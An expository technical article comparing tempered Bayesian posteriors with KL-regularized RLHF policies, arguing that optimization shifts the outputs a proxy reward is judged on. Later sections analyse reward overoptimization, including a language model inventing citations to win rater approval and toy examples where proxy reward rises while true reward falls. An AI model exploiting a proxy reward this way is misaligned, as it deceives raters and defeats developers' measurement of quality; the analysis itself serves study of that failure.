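# Why an Optimizing Policy Breaks the Fixed-Data Assumption of Tempered Posteriors

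## What are a tempered posterior and a KL-regularized policy, and why do they share a formula?

In Bayesian statistics, a tempered posterior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters, obtained by updating prior beliefs on data while giving the data less than full weight. Statisticians use tempering to protect against models that are wrong. In machine learning, a KL-regularized policy is a probability distribution over outputs, such as a language model's replies, that scores well on some measure of quality while staying close to an earlier version of the same system. Developers use it to fine-tune language models on human preferences. Both multiply a starting distribution by the exponential of a score. They differ in at least one way, because the data behind a posterior stay fixed during the update, while a policy under optimization produces new outputs, and its score has to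 be accurate for those. Staying close to the earlier system therefore may not protect against a faulty score for the same reason that tempering protects against a faulty model.

### Bayes' rule with a weaker likelihood

A Bayesian analysis starts from a model, meaning a family of distributions in which each value of a parameter θ is one candidate account of how the data D arose. The prior p(θ) records how plausible each value looked before the data came in. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability of the observed data if θ were the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the result is the posterior:

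p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ)·p(D|θ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant", here the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The rule assumes that some θ in the family is the true one. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no parameter value describes the process that generated the data, and adds that in practice models are almost never correct. Collecting more data removes the influence of a bad prior but does not generally fix misspecification. Even with unlimited data, a misspecified model converges (under regularity conditions) to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the true process, and that value depends on the inputs in the sample.

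Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate. If L(θ;D) stands for the negative log-likelihood, the tempered posterior is

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ)·exp(−η·L(θ;D))

At η = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and at η = 0 it equals the prior because the data have no effect. In between, it is more spread out than the ordinary posterior. For independent observations, L is a sum with one term per observation, so setting η to 0.5 counts each observation as half an observation.

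L need not come from a likelihood at all. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, let L be any loss that connects a parameter to the data. Someone who wants the median of a population, for example, can use the absolute error |θ − x| for each observation x and never write down a model of the population. To justify the update they treat the choice of a belief distribution q as a decision problem, in which the best q minimizes

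E_q[L(θ;D)] + KL(q‖p)

Here E_q is an average over values of θ drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any two distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from q, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if q gives probability to something that p rules out. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ.

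The first term of the objective measures fit to the data, and the second measures departure from the prior. Multiplying the loss by η, or equivalently the divergence by 1/η, produces the tempered version. Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on one observation and then on another give the same beliefs as updating on both at once. They call this requirement coherence and prove that the divergence must be KL to meet it. Jewson remarks that the argument also gives ordinary Bayesian updating a meaning when the model is wrong, provided one accepts the objective as the right way to grade beliefs.

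A general loss such as absolute error has no natural scale, unlike a log-likelihood, whose scale is fixed because probability densities must integrate to one. Multiplying the absolute error by ten leaves the best θ unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower. η therefore has to be chosen on other grounds, and the same problem arises with rewards below.

### Why statisticians temper, and how much it helps

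One reason to lower η is that the posterior can be overconfident. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that misspecification can leave the posterior in the right place with the wrong width. A region with 95% posterior probability should contain the best-fitting parameter in about 95% of repeated samples, but under a wrong model the actual rate can fall arbitrarily far below that. Lowering η widens the posterior, so a suitable η can bring the rate closer to 95%. Wu and Martin compared four methods of choosing η from data. The one designed to match the nominal coverage tended to do best, though in some of their examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four to correct.

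The more dramatic reason for tempering is that an ordinary posterior can fail to find the best-fitting parameter. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced this failure in a regression that looks harmless. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw an input x uniformly between −1 and 1 and set the response y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The correct curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, which is included in their family of models, polynomials up to degree 50 with noise of constant size. Only the constant-noise assumption is wrong, because about half of the points have no noise.

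Those easy points ruin the inference, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. With 100 observations, the standard posterior overfits badly enough to predict poorly, and in experiments of this kind its mass shifts to increasingly complex models as the sample grows. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained on only the noisy points, for which the model is correct, standard Bayes did very well.

Their repair, SafeBayes, tries candidate values of η between 0 and 1. For each candidate, it goes through the observations in order and computes the log loss on each one, averaged over the tempered posterior from the earlier observations. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. In the polynomial example, this η was about 0.4 and gave good predictions. Treating η as another unknown and estimating it with Bayes' rule works much less well. When they tried this in a related regression, the η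 it chose regularized far too little.

Why should a smaller η cure anything? A Bayesian forecast is an average over many members of the family, and the average need not belong to the family itself. In the bad case the average comes closer to the truth, by the log score, than any single member does, so the posterior never has to settle on the best-fitting one. Wu and Martin set out the cure by way of a hypothetical model with densities

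p_true(x,y)·[p(y|x,θ) / p(y|x,θ_best)]^η

where p_true is the real process and θ_best the best-fitting parameter. At θ = θ_best the bracket equals one, so the density is exactly the truth and this model is correctly specified. Neither p_true nor θ_best varies with θ, which means that both drop out of Bayes' rule, and the ordinary posterior of the hypothetical model is the tempered posterior of the original one. The construction only yields a legitimate model if η is small enough. Nobody can compute the threshold, because nobody has p_true, and SafeBayes is a way of guessing it from data.

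Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated the inconsistency by simulation but did not prove it for this setting, and they say that whether anything similar happens with real-world data needs further study. In a variant with a single large model, ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed a vastly larger sample than a correct model would.

Tempering seems to improve prediction less in more typical problems. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 data sets from a normal distribution and tempered with values of η from 0.01 to 100. Across a wide range of η, the distance between the resulting forecast and the true distribution hardly changed. They then proved more generally that, as data accumulate, the forecasts for every η in a fixed positive range converge to the forecast from the single best estimate. The proof does not need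 the model to be correct, and it covers general losses as well as likelihoods. It does need the posterior to concentrate around one value, which did not happen in the coin-toss regression, so the two findings are compatible. η can still matter in small samples, as it did for some of the simulated data sets in a coin-flipping experiment with 100 observations.

Point estimates behave similarly. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023) showed in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* that for a fixed η, the posterior's limiting variance is divided by η, while its mean behaves like the maximum likelihood estimate, the estimate one would get with no tempering and no prior. When the model is wrong, tempering therefore widens the posterior but does not center it on a better estimate in large samples.

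In practice η is rarely fixed in advance. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated a regression with a relevant predictor missing and compared several methods for choosing η as the sample size n grew from 100 to 5,000. With SafeBayes, η approached a constant. With Bayesian cross-validation, which scores forecasts of held-out points, η fell to zero at a rate of roughly 1/n. When the data were split into a training and a test set, η was effectively infinite about half the time, which removed the prior's influence, and otherwise fell slowly to zero.

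The rates matter because the total weight on the data is about n·η. If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, this weight stops growing and the prior never loses its influence. Ray and colleagues prove that η must shrink more slowly than 1/n for the posterior to take on its usual bell shape around the maximum likelihood estimate, and more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to match that estimate to the usual accuracy. In their analysis of 1988 wage data from 28,155 American workers, the fast-vanishing pattern did not appear, and SafeBayes mostly gave an η close to 1, which means hardly any tempering. The advice to temper if you distrust the model is therefore incomplete without a way to choose η, and respectable methods give very different values.

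### A policy with a penalty

Here, a policy π is a distribution over outputs x. For a language model, x is a piece of text, usually a reply to a prompt, which the notation omits. Developers commonly fit language models to human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then fine-tune the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly.

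The score is a proxy reward r̂ that stands in for the true reward r, which measures what people want from the text. The difference e = r̂ − r is the proxy error. Among the many reasons e can be nonzero, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, list the reward model's limited ability to fit the feedback, its vulnerability to adversarial examples, and biases in who does the annotating. Annotators also disagree with each other. In two well-known projects that the paper cites, agreement between them was 68% and 72%.

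Maximizing the average of r̂ and nothing else has an unwelcome solution, which is to emit the single highest-scoring text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it has nothing to do with proxy error, since it would happen with a perfect reward too. In experiments it shows up as repetitive, less fluent text. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy π0, the model as it was before the optimization:

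J(π) = E_π[r̂(x)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

The penalty strength β sets how much extra reward it takes to justify a given departure from π0.

The policy that maximizes J has a closed form, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one average gives

J(π) = −β·E_π[log π(x) − log π0(x) − r̂(x)/β]

Now define a new distribution

π_β(x) = π0(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β) / Z

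where Z is the sum of π0(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β) over all outputs. From the definition, log π0(x) + r̂(x)/β equals log π_β(x) + log Z. Putting that into the previous line gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_β. So the best policy is π_β ∝ π0·exp(r̂/β), an exponential tilt of π0. Bissiri and colleagues derive their posterior by the same rearrangement, but they minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward.

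As a toy example of the tilt, suppose that only three outputs exist. The first columns of this table give their base probabilities and proxy rewards, and the remaining columns give the best policy for three penalty strengths.

| Output | π0 | r̂ | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.591 | 0.294 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.115 | 0.421 | 0.888 |
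| KL(π‖π0), in nats | | | 0.04 | 0.68 | 2.37 |

Output C starts out rare. It stays uncommon under a strong penalty and becomes the most likely output under a weak one. The calculation is the same whether or not C deserves its score of 3.

The same table also shows tempered posteriors. If A, B and C are parameter values with prior probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the numbers under r̂ are their log-likelihoods relative to A's, then the last three columns are the posteriors for η = 1/3, η = 1 and η = 2.

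### The policy as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues take this match literally. They treat π0 as a prior over texts, exp(r̂/β) as evidence, and the optimal policy as a posterior. Under this interpretation, fine-tuning is a form of variational inference, a standard technique that searches among distributions a computer can handle for the one closest to a posterior it cannot compute directly. The last line of the derivation above shows this, because raising J lowers the divergence between π and π_β.

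In an appendix, they define the evidence as an event O, "this output is optimal", whose probability given x is exp(r(x)). Rewards are never above zero, so this is a valid probability. Conditioning the base model on O by Bayes' rule gives the tilt with β = 1. For instance, if r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is what the base model would write given that the text is inoffensive. Other values of β raise the likelihood of O to the power 1/β, which is tempering in the strict sense, with η = 1/β.

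Nobody observes O in this construction. The developer stipulates it and the reward model supplies the likelihood, whereas in an ordinary posterior the likelihood scores parameter values against actual measurements. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from "the assumption" that the policy is optimal for the reward. They also concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain some experimental regularities, such as reward growing roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

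The reading has still proved useful. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) generalizes it into a view of alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents that can't be fine-tuned because the vendor offers only an interface. The method samples from the posterior directly by running several attempts at a task in parallel, estimating how much reward each will earn, dropping the unpromising ones and duplicating the rest. In three test environments (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), it beat prompting alone, and with enough computing time it also beat a standard reinforcement learning method. These results are good evidence that the equivalence is more than a matter of wording, but they don't test faulty proxies, because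 the reward in those environments comes with the task.

### Where the two columns differ

| Tempered posterior | KL-regularized policy |
|---|---|
| Parameter θ | Output x |
| Prior p(θ) | Base policy π0(x) |
| Negative loss −L(θ;D) | Proxy reward r̂(x) |
| Learning rate η | 1/β |
| Minimizes E_q[L] + (1/η)·KL(q‖p) | Maximizes E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π0) |
| Data D, inside L | No separate term; the preference data have already gone into r̂ |

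A strong penalty corresponds to a small learning rate. The problem with units also applies here. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of r̂.

The analogy does not extend to sample size. L is a sum over observations, so it grows as they accumulate, and a fixed η matters less and less in the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues. The proxy reward is a single number per output. More preference data may make that number more accurate, but the number does not grow with the amount of data, so the base policy's influence at a given β does not fade in the same way. The theorem therefore does not show that the choice of β hardly matters.

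The largest difference is in the first row. A posterior is a distribution over parameters and expresses uncertainty about a single unknown quantity. If it gives a bad value of θ a 5% probability, the analyst believes there is a 5% chance that this value is the true one. A policy is a distribution over outputs, so if it gives bad outputs a 5% probability, one reply in twenty will be bad. Concentrating on one value is normally a sign of success for a posterior, but for a policy it is the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent.

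A developer could also treat the reward model's parameter as uncertain in the ordinary Bayesian way and put a tempered posterior on it, which would be the direct counterpart of what Grünwald and van Ommen did. The usual recipe instead fits one reward model, treats r̂ as known, and then applies the penalty to the texts.

Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to prevent collapse, and they treat the reward model's faults as a separate limitation of the method. They do not claim that the penalty makes up for a bad reward model. That stronger claim comes from reading across the rows of the table. A statistician who distrusts the model lowers η and ends up nearer the prior, just as a developer who distrusts the proxy raises β and ends up nearer the base policy. If both the formula and the motive are the same, a penalty toward the base policy should guard against a wrong proxy as tempering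 guards against a wrong model.

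## What does a tempered posterior assume about its data?

Tempering protects a posterior under certain assumptions about the data, and a penalty can protect a policy in the same way only if those assumptions carry over. The doubtful assumption is that the data are fixed, which can mean at least three things. Data are *observed* when the analyst has the sample and conditions on it. A loss is *unresponsive* when L(θ;D) stays the same whatever posterior the analyst forms from it. Inputs are *representative* when those a model receives in use follow the same distribution as those in the sample.

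### Which guarantee needs which meaning

Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs given a particular D, so it requires only observed data. The coherence requirement of Bissiri and colleagues, that updating in two steps should give the same result as updating in one, also concerns only data already observed.

The claim that the tempered posterior is the best distribution by their objective also needs an unresponsive loss. Write p_η for the tempered posterior and Z for its normalizing constant. Then

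E_q[L(θ;D)] + (1/η)·KL(q‖p) = (1/η)·KL(q‖p_η) − (1/η)·log Z

When L does not depend on q, neither p_η nor Z does, so the right-hand side is smallest at q = p_η. If forming q changed the data used to score it, p_η and Z would both change with q, and setting q equal to p_η would no longer guarantee the lowest total. This cannot happen with an ordinary data set, because the measurements are made before the posterior is computed. The derivation of the optimal policy makes the same assumption by treating r̂(x) as a number that does not depend on π. A reward model satisfies this assumption if developers freeze it before optimization.

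Representative inputs matter for prediction. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) explains that the average loss on a sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in use when the sample and future data come from the same distribution. This is no longer true under covariate shift, a change in how often inputs occur while the response to each input stays the same. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each observation after fitting it to the others, has the same limitation. Future inputs don't appear in Bayes' rule or the equation above, so neither can correct for unrepresentative inputs. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) makes the related point that Bayesian inference does not readily give high-probability guarantees about performance outside the sample.

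### Choosing inputs from earlier observations

It is tempting to conclude that Bayesian updating breaks down as soon as a learner picks its own inputs. That goes too far. Suppose an experimenter chooses each input x_j by some rule Λ that looks at the history H_{j−1}, meaning all earlier inputs and responses, and then observes the response y_j. The probability of the whole data set is

p(D|θ) = ∏_j Λ(x_j|H_{j−1})·p(y_j|x_j,θ)

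The Λ terms do not contain θ, so they multiply the likelihood of every θ by the same amount and cancel in the normalization, as Du, Nair and Janson (2025) point out in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*. The posterior is therefore what it would be if someone had fixed these inputs in advance. Raising the likelihood to a power η does not change this, because the Λ terms still cancel. This holds for any such rule Λ, including one that favors inputs with high responses.

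The cancellation requires that the rule depend on θ only through past observations, a condition that *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) describes as the only substantive restriction in its setting. A doctor who privately knew how well a drug worked, and chose patients accordingly without recording that knowledge, would violate it. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) also requires each response to depend on the current input and θ but not separately on the history. A patient who built up a tolerance to the drug would violate that, unless the model included the earlier doses. *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) relates the underlying idea to Rubin's 1976 argument that an analyst using the likelihood can ignore why some values are missing if the reason depends only on recorded values.

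Sequential choice can damage coverage, the rate at which 95% regions contain the truth in repeated experiments. Du and colleagues discuss an experiment that assigns two treatments in batches by Thompson sampling, which gives each treatment in proportion to the current posterior probability that it is better. If the treatments are equally good, their sample means do not become normally distributed even in very large samples. The Bayesian interval still approaches the standard confidence interval, but neither has its stated coverage. The effect of a bad prior can also last a long time, because an efficient algorithm rarely tries the treatment that looks worse and so learns little about it.

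These problems matter to anyone who reports error bars, but they don't change the posterior formula. Du and colleagues also assume that the model of the responses is correct. If it is wrong and the inputs also shift, a different problem arises.

### The best-fitting parameter depends on the inputs

For a model that predicts responses from inputs, the best-fitting parameter is the θ that minimizes

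E_{x∼p_sample} [ KL( p_true(·|x) ‖ p(·|x,θ) ) ]

For each input x, the bracket measures how far the model's distribution of responses is from the true one. The average weights each x by how often it appears in the sample.

If the model is correct, some θ makes the bracketed divergence zero at every x. Divergences are never negative, so this θ minimizes the average however the inputs are weighted (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). If the model is wrong, no θ makes the divergence zero at every x the input distribution covers. The best-fitting θ then balances errors at different inputs, so changing the input distribution generally changes which θ fits best.

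For example, suppose the true response to x is x², and each measurement adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst knows the noise level but fits a straight line. Because the noise level is known, the best-fitting line has the smallest average squared error, and its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. For inputs uniform on [0,1], the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2)·(1/3) = 1/12. The variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the averages of x and x², which are 1/2 and 1/3, so its intercept is −1/6. The same calculation works for other intervals.

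| Inputs in the sample | Best-fitting line | Mean squared error on [0,1] | Mean squared error on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| Uniform on [0,2] | y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Uniform on [1,2] | y = 3x − 13/6 | 1.34 | 0.0056 |

The first and last rows mirror each other. Each line fits its own interval closely and does equally badly on the other one.

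Errors here are measured against x² without the noise. On [1,2], the line fitted on [0,1] has about 240 times the error of the line fitted on [1,2], and it is too low by 1 on average. Yet on [0,1] it accounts for about 94% of the variation in x². A plot of its residuals there would show some curvature, but not how the curve continues past 1. This is pure covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes but the response to a given input does not.

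The middle row also describes an experimenter who starts with inputs in [0,1] and is led by the results to choose later inputs in [1,2], if the inputs end up spread evenly over both intervals. The posterior formula is still valid for those data, but the posterior settles on a line that fits neither interval well. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) analyzes how misspecified learners that gather their own data can go wrong in this way.

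### When reweighting helps

The classic treatment is by Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He multiplies the loss on each observation by a weight that depends on its input:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_sample(x)

The weight w(x) is larger for inputs that are more common in use than in the sample. Averaging w(x) times the loss over the sample's distribution gives the average loss in use, because p_sample cancels. Shimodaira showed that in large samples these weights are best if the model is misspecified, whereas equal weights are best if it is correct. He also applied the method to Bayesian predictions. Developers can use the same weights to train a reward model.

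In the example, suppose the sample covers [0,2] and the analyst will use the line on [1,2]. Observations below 1 get a weight of 0, and those above 1 get a weight of 2. This weighting changes the fitted line from y = 2x − 2/3 to y = 3x − 13/6 and cuts the error on [1,2] from 0.089 to 0.0056, but it discards half the data. If the sample covers only [0,1], no weights can help, because it contains no observations from [1,2].

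Even with overlap, a few observations with large weights can dominate the fit. Shimodaira therefore recommends weights between equal and full for samples of moderate size. Kimura and Hino describe one such compromise, which raises w(x) to a power between 0 and 1 and accepts some bias in exchange for stability. The weights are often unknown, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) warns that errors in estimating them carry over into the fitted parameters. Its remedy adds a separate estimate of the average response to each input, and it finds the right parameters in large samples if either the estimated weights or the estimated responses are accurate.

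Shimodaira's result for correct models compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved something much stronger. For a broad class of correct parametric models, no method of any kind has a better worst-case error than ordinary maximum likelihood, up to a constant factor, once the sample is large enough. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the error in use is

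Tr(I_use·I_sample⁻¹) / n

The Fisher information matrices I_use and I_sample measure how precisely data from each input distribution determine the parameters, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_sample must be invertible, so the sample has to carry some information about every parameter. The proof does not require the weights w(x) to be bounded.

Shift still increases error when the model is correct. If the analyst fits a quadratic curve to inputs from [0,1], the trace is 3 for use on [0,1] and 255 for use on [1,2]. In least squares, the expected squared error is roughly the noise variance times the trace, divided by n. With 1,000 observations, the error is 0.00003 on the old interval and 0.0026, about 85 times as large, on the new one. With 100,000 observations, the error on the new interval would fall to 0.00003, but the straight line's error of 1.34 would not shrink.

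For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood can give the wrong parameter in cases where the weighted version gives the right one. But their guarantee for the weighted version requires bounded weights, and they prove it optimal only for specially constructed problems.

### Do flexible models escape the problem?

Ge and colleagues argue that correct specification is an increasingly reasonable assumption, because large modern models are expressive enough to come close to almost any true distribution. If so, weighting should matter less as models grow. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) reviews some evidence for this, in the form of several results where flexible models do well without weights. In experiments by Byrd and Lipton, for example, weighting affected a deep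 neural network early in training but hardly at all later.

However, most of the theoretical results in that review assume that the model class contains the truth. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied the case where it does not. They used kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on a function called the kernel. They proved that the fitted curve approaches the member of the class closest to the truth, where "closest" depends on the weights. Equal weights give the closest curve for the sample's inputs, and Shimodaira's weights give the closest curve for the inputs in use. Flexible classes can also be misspecified, for instance when every curve in the class is smooth and the true one has a jump. Added flexibility reduces the gap between the two closest curves but does not necessarily eliminate it.

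A flexible model can also leave some of its parameters unconstrained by the data. A model that divides [0,2] into 200 narrow bins and fits a separate height to each can match x² almost perfectly, so misspecification is negligible. But if the heights have independent priors, a sample from [0,1] carries no information about the bins above 1, and the posterior for those bins equals the prior for every η. The theorem for correct models does not apply, because the sample's Fisher information has no inverse. Unlike the straight line, which extrapolated wrongly, this model does not extrapolate at all. A neural network lies somewhere between these two models, and its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on its architecture and training as well as on the data.

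### What a learning rate can and cannot move

Shimodaira's weights change the best-fitting parameter because they vary across inputs. A learning rate multiplies the loss on every observation by the same number, which makes the loss flatter or steeper but doesn't move its minimum.

In the straight-line example with inputs from [0,1] and a flat prior, the posterior for the slope is normal and centers on the least-squares estimate, which is close to 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.1·√(12/(n·η)). With 1,000 observations, this is 0.011 for η = 1 and 0.11 for η = 0.01. At x = 1.5 the line predicts about 1.33 for either η. The true value is 2.25, which is eight posterior standard deviations from the prediction even with η = 0.01. The best-fitting slope on [1,2] is 3. For that slope to fall within two standard deviations of the estimate, n·η would have to drop to 0.12. The whole sample would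 then count for about an eighth of one observation, and any informative prior would determine the answer.

Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, proved that a fixed η changes the posterior's spread in large samples but not its center, provided that the tempered posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter at the usual rate. The theorem does not cover Grünwald and van Ommen's coin-toss regression at η = 1, because the ordinary posterior does not concentrate as the theorem requires. A smaller η did move that posterior, but toward the parameter that best fits the sampled inputs.

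Tempering can still be useful because a wider posterior can make an analyst less confident in a wrong answer. Avella Medina and colleagues consider an analyst who thinks there is a small chance that the model is wrong, and they measure the expected KL divergence between the reported posterior and the one a correct model would give. In large samples, some η below 1 minimizes this divergence. As the misspecification becomes more severe, the divergence grows logarithmically if the analyst uses the best η, but linearly if the analyst uses the ordinary posterior. However, Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the spread for all parameters at once.

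Choosing η from the data does not solve the problem. SafeBayes and cross-validation both score forecasts on observations from the same sample. If all of those observations lie in [0,1], the scores reflect a line's error of 0.0056 there but not its error of 1.34 on [1,2]. Kimura and Hino describe a version of cross-validation that applies Shimodaira's weights to the scores, but it also needs observations from the region where the analyst intends to use the model.

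## How does optimizing a policy change the inputs its proxy reward is judged on?

In the straight-line example, someone decided to use the line on inputs from outside the sample. Optimizing a policy can change its proxy's inputs without anyone having to decide this, because the policy's outputs are those inputs. As optimization makes some outputs more common, the proxy scores a different mix of texts from the one its developers fitted it on. Policy-induced distribution shift is any change in the inputs, or in the responses to them, caused by changing the policy. It can happen in at least four ways, which break different parts of the fixed-data assumption.

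### Four routes

Write s for a prompt and a and b for two replies to it. If a policy π writes both replies, the probability of drawing this prompt and these replies, and of a rater then preferring a, is

P(s)·π(a|s)·π(b|s)·P(a preferred to b | s)

In the simplest case, only the two π factors change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuned language models to write summaries, using a reward model trained on pairs of summaries from the base policy. As training continues, the policy's summaries resemble those pairs less and less. The assumption that the inputs are representative fails, but raters would still judge any given summary as before, so this is covariate shift. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by applying Shimodaira's weights to the comparisons, with the new policy as the distribution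 in use. P(s) and the rater's preference cancel from these weights only if the prompts and the raters have stayed the same.

In a task with several steps, optimization can also change which states a policy reaches. Suppose an agent shops online by clicking through 20 pages. If the base policy has a 1% chance on each page of following a link to an outside seller, it leaves the main site in 18% of its runs. If optimization raises that chance to 10% per page, it leaves in 88% of them. The occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, has changed far more than the agent's behavior on any one page, so representativeness fails for the states as well as the actions.

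In a random environment, the formula for the optimal policy does not quite work when applied to a whole run as a single output x. Tilting the distribution of runs by exp(r̂/β) favors every high-scoring run, including those that scored well by luck. For example, if the agent can buy a lottery ticket, the tilted distribution makes the ticket more likely to win, which no policy can do.

People can also respond to the policy. Suppose raters like replies that cite a source, and the base policy's citations are mostly genuine. Optimization makes citations common, and many of the new ones are invented. Once raters have caught a few, they start checking, and their approval rate for the same reply falls from 70% to 40%. The response to a given input has changed, so this isn't covariate shift. A frozen reward model keeps predicting 70%, so its error grows even on replies that the base policy often wrote.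 If developers use live ratings as the proxy instead, r̂(x) depends on π, the loss is no longer unresponsive, and the derivation of the optimal policy fails. Research on performative prediction describes such reactions with a distribution map, the function from a deployed model to the data distribution it produces.

Finally, the policy's outputs can become training data for the next proxy. Reward Learning on Policy, a method that Ackermann and colleagues used for comparison, samples outputs from the current policy, attaches synthetic preference labels and retrains the reward model on them. The data set D behind the proxy then depends on the policy, and r̂ becomes a new function after each round. The synthetic labels are also not observations, since no person made the judgments. Human labels would be observations, but D would still change with the policy.

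Reweighting is the hardest of these to avoid because it occurs even if developers freeze the reward model, the task has one step, and nobody reacts to the policy.

### How fast the error grows

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) compares the penalized objective J under the proxy reward with J under the true reward. The KL penalty is the same in both, so it cancels, and the difference is E_π[e], the proxy's mean error on outputs sampled from the policy. A developer who trusts the proxy overestimates J by exactly this amount.

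For the optimal policy π_β, with E_β for averages under it, the mean error is

E_β[e] = Σ π0(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β)·e(x) / Σ π0(x)·exp(r̂(x)/β)

To see how this changes as developers weaken the penalty, differentiate it with respect to 1/β. Each exponential contributes an extra factor of r̂(x), and the quotient rule gives

d E_β[e] / d(1/β) = E_β[e·r̂] − E_β[e]·E_β[r̂] = Cov_β(e, r̂)

So the mean error grows at a rate equal to the covariance of error and proxy under the current policy. The covariance under π0 gives only the initial rate.

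Because r̂ = r + e, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov_β(e, r̂) = Var_β(e) + Cov_β(e, r)

The variance is never negative, so even an error unrelated to true quality builds up, because it is part of the score the policy maximizes. The mean error falls only if the proxy tends to underrate good outputs strongly enough for the second part to outweigh the first.

The same calculation for the true reward gives a rate of Var_β(r) + Cov_β(e, r), which can be negative. Because the proxy's rate, Var_β(r̂), is never negative, a developer who weakens the penalty will see the mean proxy rise whether the outputs are getting better or worse.

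### A Gaussian example

Suppose that under π0 the true reward r and the error e are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor exp(r̂/β) equals exp(r/β)·exp(e/β), so the tilt acts on r and e separately. Multiplying a standard normal density by either factor and renormalizing moves its mean to 1/β and leaves its variance at 1. Each shift adds 1/(2β²) to the KL divergence, for a total of 1/β².

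| Policy | Mean proxy | Mean true reward | Mean error | Mean squared error | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The covariance of error and proxy is 1 at every β, so the average error grows linearly with 1/β. Half of every gain in the proxy is error, so the policy keeps improving, but only half as fast as its score. A developer who checked the proxy on base outputs would have found an average error of zero.

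The mean proxy reward here is twice the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues left this kind of square-root growth unexplained. Normally distributed scores under the base policy would be enough to produce it, at least for policies that are optimal at their β.

### When the true reward falls

The Gaussian example is mild because the true reward and the error stay independent. The three-output example can be much worse. Its outputs A, B and C had base probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose B's proxy reward is accurate but C's is all error, so the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

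| | π0 | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy | 0.400 | 0.638 | 1.549 | 2.745 |
| Mean true reward | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.081 |
| Mean error | 0.150 | 0.344 | 1.264 | 2.664 |
| Correlation of proxy and true reward | 0.47 | 0.24 | −0.27 | −0.71 |

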